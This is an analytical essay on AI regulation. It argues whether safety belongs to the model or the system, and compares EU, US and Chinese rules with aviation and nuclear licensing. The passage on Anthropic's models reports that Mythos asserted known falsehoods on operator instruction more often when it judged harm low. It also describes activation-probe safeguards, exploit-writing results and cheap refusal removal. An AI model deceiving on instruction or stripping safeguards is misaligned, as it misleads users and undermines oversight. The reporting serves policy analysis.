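In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, for most kinds of misuse, a model cannot be judged safe apart from its use. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment.

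Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that harm depends on context. An email with an urgent deadline and a link is harmless or criminal depending on where the link leads. Their second premise is that the model lacks this context, because an attacker can request the email without providing the linked page. The model therefore cannot distinguish the attacker's request from an honest marketer's, so it has to write both emails or refuse both. Their last premise is that refusing both is too great a sacrifice, since a model that would not write emails would be useless to many honest customers. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. The defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

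They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who later added misleading context. They also point out that most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so only refusing all bioengineering requests would guarantee that a model didn't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want developers to train models to refuse to produce it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. For example, a tester can measure a model's tendency to rate applicants with career gaps poorly without knowing who will use the model, though only tests of the recruitment tool would show how much that tendency affects the shortlist.

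The argument is stronger for phishing than for biology, because its last premise is weaker for biology. Far fewer people need help with engineering viruses than with writing emails, and a developer can check who they are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar trade-off for sexual images. A model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented, but they think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is justified despite the legitimate uses it blocks.

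Their biological example is also out of date. In 2024 they could argue that the information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it admits that it cannot be fully confident of this and is erring on the side of caution.

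### What every product inherits

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket claim. Cullen thinks some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it, and that deciding which takes skill.

The case for acting on the model is that its dangerous abilities recur in every product built on it. Suppose a thousand firms build on a model that can write browser attacks. Each firm could filter out requests for attacks, but an attacker needs only one that does not. If the developer trains the model to refuse these requests, or filters them before they reach it, all thousand products are safer. Defences outside the model may also be missing for some threats. Email scanners have existed for decades, but nothing comparable would stop a new pathogen.

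The case for assessing the model itself is stronger when its weights are published. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone can run one without filters or monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models, because an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account can identify its purpose better than a model processing one request at a time. The developer of an open model gives up that advantage on release, so it has to assess beforehand what the model could do without safeguards.

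Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk a model's release adds to what existing models and other tools allow. Using a framework they developed with others, they found that open models added little risk from the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk from non-consensual sexual images. This test is sensible, but its result can change with each new generation of models. It also requires someone to examine the model before release, so it is compatible with model-level duties.

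Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what a model can do from whether a product is safe. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes an agent as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness (the software that controls its tools and memory, among other things) and E is the environment it works in. On this account, safety is a property of the combination. Tests of a model are therefore better at justifying a refusal than an approval. If a tester finds one harness in which the model can attack a hospital, that shows the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but finding none shows only that the model failed to carry out such an attack in the harnesses tried.

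*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the finding in safety science that many accidents happen even though every part works as intended. This is a good reason to examine the whole system too, but not to stop testing its parts. Aviation regulators, for example, certify engines separately from the aircraft they power.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores for the model. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the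 model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

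OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of truncating it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

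Other companies can do this too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Building a harness requires no training, so it would not count towards the compute threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under EU law.

A regulator that had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do in a product. To approve a model based on its capabilities, a regulator would have to use the best harness available, record which one it used, and test again when somebody built a better one. Retesting is the hardest step, because the approval could become outdated even if the model didn't change.

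Both the model and the harness affect the score. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, an even larger difference than changing Astra's harness made. The scores are little guide to danger, because puzzle games do not test whether a model would help somebody attack a hospital. They are a good reason not to approve a model on one score, but they do not count against testing before release, because the adapter existed on the day of the launch and, according to TNW, used features that any developer could call.

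### One model in two products

Two days before Astra's launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations. Anthropic describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Mythos has looser safeguards for work in biology and cybersecurity.

In Fable, a probe screens all traffic for signs of cyber activity by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead. These filters triggered consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so on such tasks Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, Mythos produced working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, although the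 test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

A single decision on the weights would therefore suit one of the two products badly. Approving the model for everyone would let the public use the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers, while refusing approval would deny the public Fable as well. An approval would also have to cover the safeguards and the permitted customers, as the licence in Senator Romney's April 2024 framework could have done.

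Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level model, but released a public version less than three months later. The public version had new safeguards that blocked the most dangerous uses, so what was safe to release depended partly on the software around the model.

Anthropic based its cyber risk assessment on tests of the model without safeguards, and the results led it to add extra protection to the public version. Testing the model alone helped Anthropic find out what the safeguards had to prevent, though it could not show that Fable was safe.

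The evidence for the safeguards comes largely from Anthropic, which calls getting around them extremely difficult but not impossible. They would not restrain someone who stole the weights and ran them elsewhere, and they cover only certain subjects. In tests, Anthropic found Mythos less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When the operator instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. Fable has the same weights, so a software firm that builds on it will probably inherit that tendency, which is the kind of fault that the case for model duties concerns.

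Even identifying the approved product is difficult. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a company can change a hosted model's weights, filters or servers without changing its public name. A regulator would therefore need a way to check that the "Fable 5.1" on sale was still the configuration it had tested.

### Training compute as a first filter

Regulators cannot examine every model this closely, so most frontier rules use training compute to select models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains that more training compute tends to make a model more capable, and that a more capable model may be more dangerous. Both relationships are approximate. Astra's scores in the ARC Prize results ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, although its training compute was the same throughout.

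The link between training compute and capability weakened when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that o1 had learned to reason before answering and did better on many tasks when given more time to do so. The computing a model uses while answering, called inference compute, does not count as training compute. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that most American proposals set as a threshold. A developer could also run dozens of such small models together.

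Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could once track the resources a company was gathering for a large pretraining run and roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. This works less well as companies find other ways to improve their models.

As of September 2026, the law still did not account for inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on inference.

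A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Agence Europe counted about 40 people working on AI safety at the AI Office, so 165 models would mean about four per person. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it then needs another basis for deciding which models matter.

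Defenders of compute thresholds largely concede that the thresholds are imprecise. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats the threshold only as a way to select models for closer attention, such as capability tests and incident monitoring. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests should not be the main trigger because they cannot cover every possible risk, but that regulators can use them to adjust the threshold over time.

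Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute thresholds, but they also give a good reason not to replace them with a direct test of danger. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have an incentive not to look for those properties.

Compute is therefore defensible as a first filter, provided that regulators can add the models it misses and remove those it wrongly includes. The EU Act allows for both, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and a provider can contest its classification. The FRONTIER Act contains no equivalent power to designate a model.

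### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the law single out companies than models. Their illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. It would cover the maker of o1-mini regardless of how little compute that model needed. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often.

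Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not normally become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Widely used AI systems are more like the bank's products because they need continuous monitoring and protection against new attacks.

Some risks would not appear in a test of any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret and build its own model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might also have a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has the data. Each model might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

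Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think rules on use can replace rules on developers. Users can do little about a model that learned to deceive during training, and they may be its victims. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. They argue that under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

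In the model tier, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would replace compute as the trigger and put more weight on a company's security, testing and internal controls. Part of this has already happened. The EU's code of practice requires a safety framework that covers all of a company's most capable models, and the FRONTIER Act combines training compute with revenue and spending. The proposal would still keep tests of individual models within a company-wide regime, and the software firm would still need information from the AI company about the particular model it is building on.

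A spending threshold would also miss a newcomer that built a dangerous model for $200 million, or somebody who removed the refusals from an open model at little cost. A regulator would still need the power to designate such cases individually.

The proposal would replace very little in the system tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave out narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces. They accept that some rules on use may be warranted, and that impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. Neither the software firm nor the supermarket chain is likely to spend close to $1 billion on AI research. If legislators adopted the proposal and dropped the system duties, nobody would have a specific duty under AI law to check whether the recruitment tool ranks parents too low.

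The proposal specifies which companies to regulate but deliberately leaves open how strict the rules should be. That is a serious omission if the rules mainly hold companies to their own safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, complains that over the past two years all three leading companies have retreated from or found ways around their own safety promises. Regulating the organisation would not prevent this unless the law also set a minimum standard that the company could not rewrite.

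## How closely these laws match certifying a design and licensing its operation

The table compares AI law with six features of design certification and operating licences in aviation and nuclear law. A match is full if the law has the feature. It is partial if the feature covers only some cases, or if a company makes a decision that the FAA or the NRC would make in its own field. The licensing proposals and the FRONTIER Act are not law.

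| Feature | EU Act: models | EU Act: high-risk systems | US licensing proposals | US development and use rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | **Absent.** Notice, documents and risk work, but no decision (Articles 52, 53, 55) | **Partial.** Assessment before sale, usually by the provider itself (Article 43) | **Full** in the Romney framework and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft; partial or unspecified in the others | **Absent.** A published report (SB 53, section 22757.12; FRONTIER Act) or a bias audit with no pass mark (Local Law 144) |
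| Defined range of conditions | **Partial.** Intended tasks and acceptable uses, for information (Annex XII) | **Full.** Intended purpose and instructions (Articles 3(12), 13, 26) | **Partial.** Limits on who may have the model (Romney framework, Center's draft) | **Partial.** Reports state intended uses and restrictions (FRONTIER Act) |
| Operator may rely on the approval | **Absent.** Builders receive information, not a finding (Articles 25(4), 53(1)(b)) | **Partial.** Deployers need not repeat the assessment, but it is usually the provider's own (Articles 26, 43(2)) | **Absent.** Customers have no case of their own to prove | **Absent.** No official finding about the model or tool |
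| Operator needs its own permission | **Absent.** Builders need none | **Absent,** except for some police uses of biometrics (Articles 5(3), 26) | **Partial** in the Center's draft, for companies that run a model; absent or unspecified in the others | **Absent.** Employers owe an audit and notice (Local Law 144) |
| Changes need fresh approval | **Absent.** Large modifications bring duties (2025 guidelines) | **Partial.** New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)) | **Full** in the Center's draft; partial or unspecified in the others | **Absent.** A new model needs a new report (SB 53, FRONTIER Act) |
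| Regulator can suspend | **Partial.** Restriction, withdrawal or recall after release (Article 93) | **Partial.** The same powers over systems (Article 75(1d)) | **Partial.** A veto on release (December 2024 bill) | **Partial.** Suspension or restriction by the Secretary of Commerce (FRONTIER Act) |

The EU Act fully matches reactor certification in only one respect, which is that an assessment covers a limited range of conditions. A provider assesses a high-risk system for a stated purpose, and the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions. If the software firm assessed its recruitment tool for office jobs, the supermarket chain cannot assume the assessment covers hiring drivers, just as a power company cannot assume a certified reactor suits a site outside the certified parameters. However, the software firm sets its own limits, and usually no regulator reviews them before sale.

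### Notifying the AI Office

The AI Office can receive a great deal of information about a model before its release, but this does not amount to approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on how approval might work for frontier AI, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has explicitly approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. An AI company that follows the EU's code of practice carries out the experiments and reports the results, but it doesn't need explicit approval. By contrast, *Certified Safe* notes that reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration have six to ten months to decide whether to approve a drug.

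*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* (ai-act-law.eu) requires a notification that helps determine which duties the provider has, but not whether it may sell the model.

The European Commission's compliance dialogues are closer to consultation with a powerful supervisor than to approval. A company that hears serious objections in a dialogue may well delay its release, since the Commission could later fine it. But the Act doesn't oblige the company to wait for the dialogue to finish, and the dialogue need not produce a decision that a system builder could cite.

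Among the American proposals, only the Romney framework and the Center for AI Policy's draft clearly would require a regulator to approve particular models before release. The 2023 outline would license the company, the December 2024 bill would let officials veto a release, and the 2025 bill would require tests but set no standard for passing them.

### Systems that need an outside certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI statistically, says the Act's high-risk systems must pass conformity assessments before they enter the market. That is accurate, but it makes the assessments sound more like official approvals than they are. The software firm, for instance, assesses its own recruitment tool.

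Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, whose text predates the 2026 amendments, some providers of biometric systems and many makers of AI products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, must wait for an assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. For them, the law's requirement for prior approval almost fully matches that of certification and licensing.

The main remaining difference is who approves. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that EU product law relies on private assessment bodies, which a public accreditation body in each country checks and monitors. They note that scholars have criticised this arrangement because the private bodies have contracts with the companies they assess. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but have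 a stake in it. The 2026 amendments partly address the criticism for systems that the AI Office supervises, because the notified body acts for the Commission, although the provider still pays it.

Jacobs and colleagues are more worried about which products need an outside assessment. The Act relies on older product laws to decide this, and lawmakers designed the categories in those laws around the product's dangers. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these categories don't adequately account for risks specific to AI. Aviation law handles novelty better, through the FAA's special conditions.

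### What a builder could rely on

The software firm cannot rely on its supplier's compliance to prove any part of its own case, because the presumption of conformity in Article 53(4) covers only the model provider's duties. A finality rule like the NRC's would not help much on its own. Even if the AI Office examined the AI company and declared it fully compliant with Articles 53 and 55, the software firm would still have almost everything to prove. Those articles concern documentation, copyright and systemic risk, while the firm has to show that its tool ranks applicants accurately and withstands hidden instructions in CVs. To save the firm work, the AI Office would have to make findings on questions the firm also has to answer, such as how often a particular version of the model misreads Polish CVs.

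The AI Office would also need a standard to judge models against. *Bounding the Black Box* finds that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or specifies how to verify that a system stays within it. The NRC can settle a question about a reactor's containment because it has a fixed dose limit. If the AI Office found only that a model's accuracy was "appropriate", a national authority could reasonably ask which uses it was appropriate for.

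The American licensing proposals have the opposite gap. Under the Romney framework, a regulator would decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, but a hospital using the model would not have to prove anything to a regulator. The licence could reassure the hospital when it chose a supplier, but the hospital would have no application of its own that the earlier decision could simplify.

The supermarket chain can rely on the software firm's assessment in an everyday sense, because Article 26 does not require the chain to retest the tool. But unless a notified body was involved, the chain is relying on the firm's own word, backed by the threat of penalties.

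### Permission to use a system

The Act's duties on deployers and New York City's bias audit requirement are not licence conditions, because nobody outside the organisation decides whether it is fit to use the system.

The EU Act comes closest to the aviation pattern in its rules on live facial recognition by the police. Suppose a police force wants to use it at a railway station in 2028, and the provider has had no harmonised standards to apply. The market surveillance authority must act as the notified body and assess the system before it is sold. The force then generally needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority before it switches the system on. Public authorities therefore examine both the design and its use.

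Even here, the authorisation covers only one operation. If suitable standards are published and the provider applies them in full, it can choose to assess its own system instead of getting the first approval. Neither approval covers a general-purpose model that the system might use.

### Changing an aircraft and changing a model

Suppose an engineering company wants to cut a cargo door into a passenger aircraft that another company designed. If the change is major but does not require a new type certificate, eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* requires the engineering company to apply to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate. The original manufacturer would also need the FAA's approval, but could amend its own certificate instead.

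The applicant must show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements, including those on noise, emissions or fuel efficiency if the change affects them in specified ways. If the FAA agrees, the supplemental certificate consists of the agency's approval of the change and the type certificate it issued earlier. The engineering company therefore builds on the original approval and adds what it has proved about the door. The company can then obtain airworthiness certificates for converted aircraft, and can let another company use the approved conversion if it gives written permission.

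Under the EU's guidelines on modified models, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, much as the engineering company concentrates on the door. But the modifier has no approval of the original model to build on, and nobody has to approve the change.

The triggers also differ. Part 21 treats a design change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, structural strength or reliability. A small hole in the wrong part of a fuselage can therefore be a major change, even if it costs little to cut. The EU's one-third compute threshold does not cover somebody who removes a model's refusals with a short training run. A rule like Part 21's would, but it would be harder to apply because a firm could not classify its change by looking up one number.

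Article 43(4) is closer to aviation because it depends on what a change does to a system. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer and nobody sells it again. If a notified body had to assess the system the first time, the provider will generally need one again, unless it has since applied standards that let it assess the system itself. The software firm that provides the recruitment tool only has to repeat its own assessment.

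### Powers to stop a product

The EU Act allows a product to be stopped at two levels. The AI Office can order the AI company to withdraw its model, which could disable every tool built on it. The authority responsible for the recruitment tool can withdraw that tool while leaving the model on sale. This resembles the difference between suspending an aircraft's type certificate and suspending one airline's certificate.

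The important difference is that an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for the regulator to decide on its application, whereas an AI company under investigation can normally keep selling its model until the authority intervenes.

### China's filing and registration

China's separation of models from applications comes closer to two approvals. The Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures on generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

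A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for companies, explains how to file a large model. The company submits a security assessment report, a list of blocked keywords, test questions, and information on its training data. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content controls and some without. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national regulator reviews it again and issues a filing number. If it fails, the company must make changes or start again.

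An application that directly calls a filed model, for example through an API, needs only a registration. Local regulators handle these registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Under the Guangzhou guide, the applicant need not submit a security assessment report. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications or functions had completed a registration. Six months earlier, the totals were 868 and 530, according to *企业AI备案了吗*, Mondaq's practice note for companies.

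The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests putting something on record, and some filings in China are little more than that. For example, the Guangzhou guide quotes an older rule under which companies file certain recommendation algorithms within ten working days after starting a service. The large-model filing looks like approval in substance, because officials test the model and can reject it. The regulator's November notice does not explicitly require a company to wait for its number before launching, but Mondaq describes filing and registration as procedures to complete before launch. It also reports that regulators began an enforcement campaign in April 2026 that made companies' failure to complete these procedures a priority.

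China also has a limited form of reliance. An application built on a filed model can use the lighter procedure, so its builder benefits from a review the regulator has already carried out. The builder must still register and meet its own duties on content and personal data. The practice note describes a company that assumed its supplier's filing covered its product and was told by the local regulator to correct this. The regulator's notice also requires a live application to display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, so users can at least see which model is behind it.

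The second step is still a poor match for an operating licence. It falls on whoever offers an application to the public, which makes it more like approval to install a certified engine in an aircraft. A company that uses a chatbot only among its own staff generally needs neither filing nor registration. It is less clear whether products sold to businesses are covered. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, thinks they may be if those businesses use them to serve the public. The recruitment tool, which only the supermarket chain's recruiters use, would probably not need filing or registration, although the EU classifies it as high-risk.

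A filing number is also not good evidence that a model is safe in every sense. The keywords and test questions in the Guangzhou guide, and the focus on public opinion, suggest that content control is a large part of the review. A regulator could accept a model's answers on political subjects without establishing whether the model rates career gaps unfairly.

The rules on changes are also less definite than the EU's. Mondaq's note says that writing prompts or connecting a filed model to a company's documents does not normally change its status, but substantial retraining may require the company to file its own service. No public rule sets a numerical limit. The note suggests considering whether the weights and capabilities have changed and who controls the result. These factors relate more directly to the danger than a share of training compute does, but a company cannot be sure in advance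 how a regulator will weigh them.

### Two readings of the EU Act

The EU Act might be an early version of a scheme with two approvals, or a product-safety law of a different kind. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) comes fairly close to the first reading. It describes the most capable models as subject to their own duties on systemic risk, and also to the Act's ordinary rules when people use them in areas such as critical infrastructure or access to education. Teichmann's division of duties between those who build models and those who adapt or deploy them also supports the first reading. Neither source describes these duties as two approvals, so the first reading goes beyond what they say.

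The best argument for the comparison is that the Act could come closer to certification and licensing. Companies that follow the code of practice already send the AI Office a safety report around the time of release. Legislators could add a waiting period and an approval decision without requiring a new kind of evidence. For systems, Article 43(6) already lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The software firm could then need an outside certificate for its recruitment tool.

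But that power covers only systems, and the Commission could not use it to require approval of models or to license employers. Without those changes, using the power would only make product certification stricter. The 2026 amendments also show no clear movement towards two approvals. They made the AI Office responsible for a few outside assessments but postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems.

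Jacobs and colleagues provide the strongest support for the product-safety reading by tracing the system rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for laws on products such as toys and machinery. The template has eight types of assessment, labelled A to H, with different degrees of outside involvement. The notified-body procedure for biometric systems largely copies a variant called H1. Under this framework, a manufacturer is responsible for its product, outside bodies check some of the riskier ones, and the buyer of a toy does not need a licence. That explains why the Act has so many self-assessments and no general licence for deployers.

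European lawmakers could also have used a closer equivalent of aircraft certification, the type approval that vehicles need before sale. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) cites those existing checks among the reasons why the automotive industry is largely exempt from the Act's own assessments. Lawmakers kept official design approval for cars and aircraft but chose another method for most AI systems.

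The product-safety reading does not fully fit the Act either. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how the Act began within a product-safety framework and the European Parliament then pressed for a fundamental-rights agenda as well. This helps to explain why a public hospital must assess a system's effect on people's rights, a duty one would not expect the buyer of a lift to have. The reading is weakest for general-purpose models, which have no conformity assessment, CE marking or notified body, and whose providers are supervised directly by a central office.

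The product-safety reading is therefore right about high-risk systems, although the rules for them also include some protections for fundamental rights. The model duties are better understood as continuing supervision of the companies that supply models, though legislators could turn them into an approval scheme. Calling them an early form of certification overstates the importance of the evidence the AI Office collects, because a company can supply all of it and release the model without any decision from the Office.
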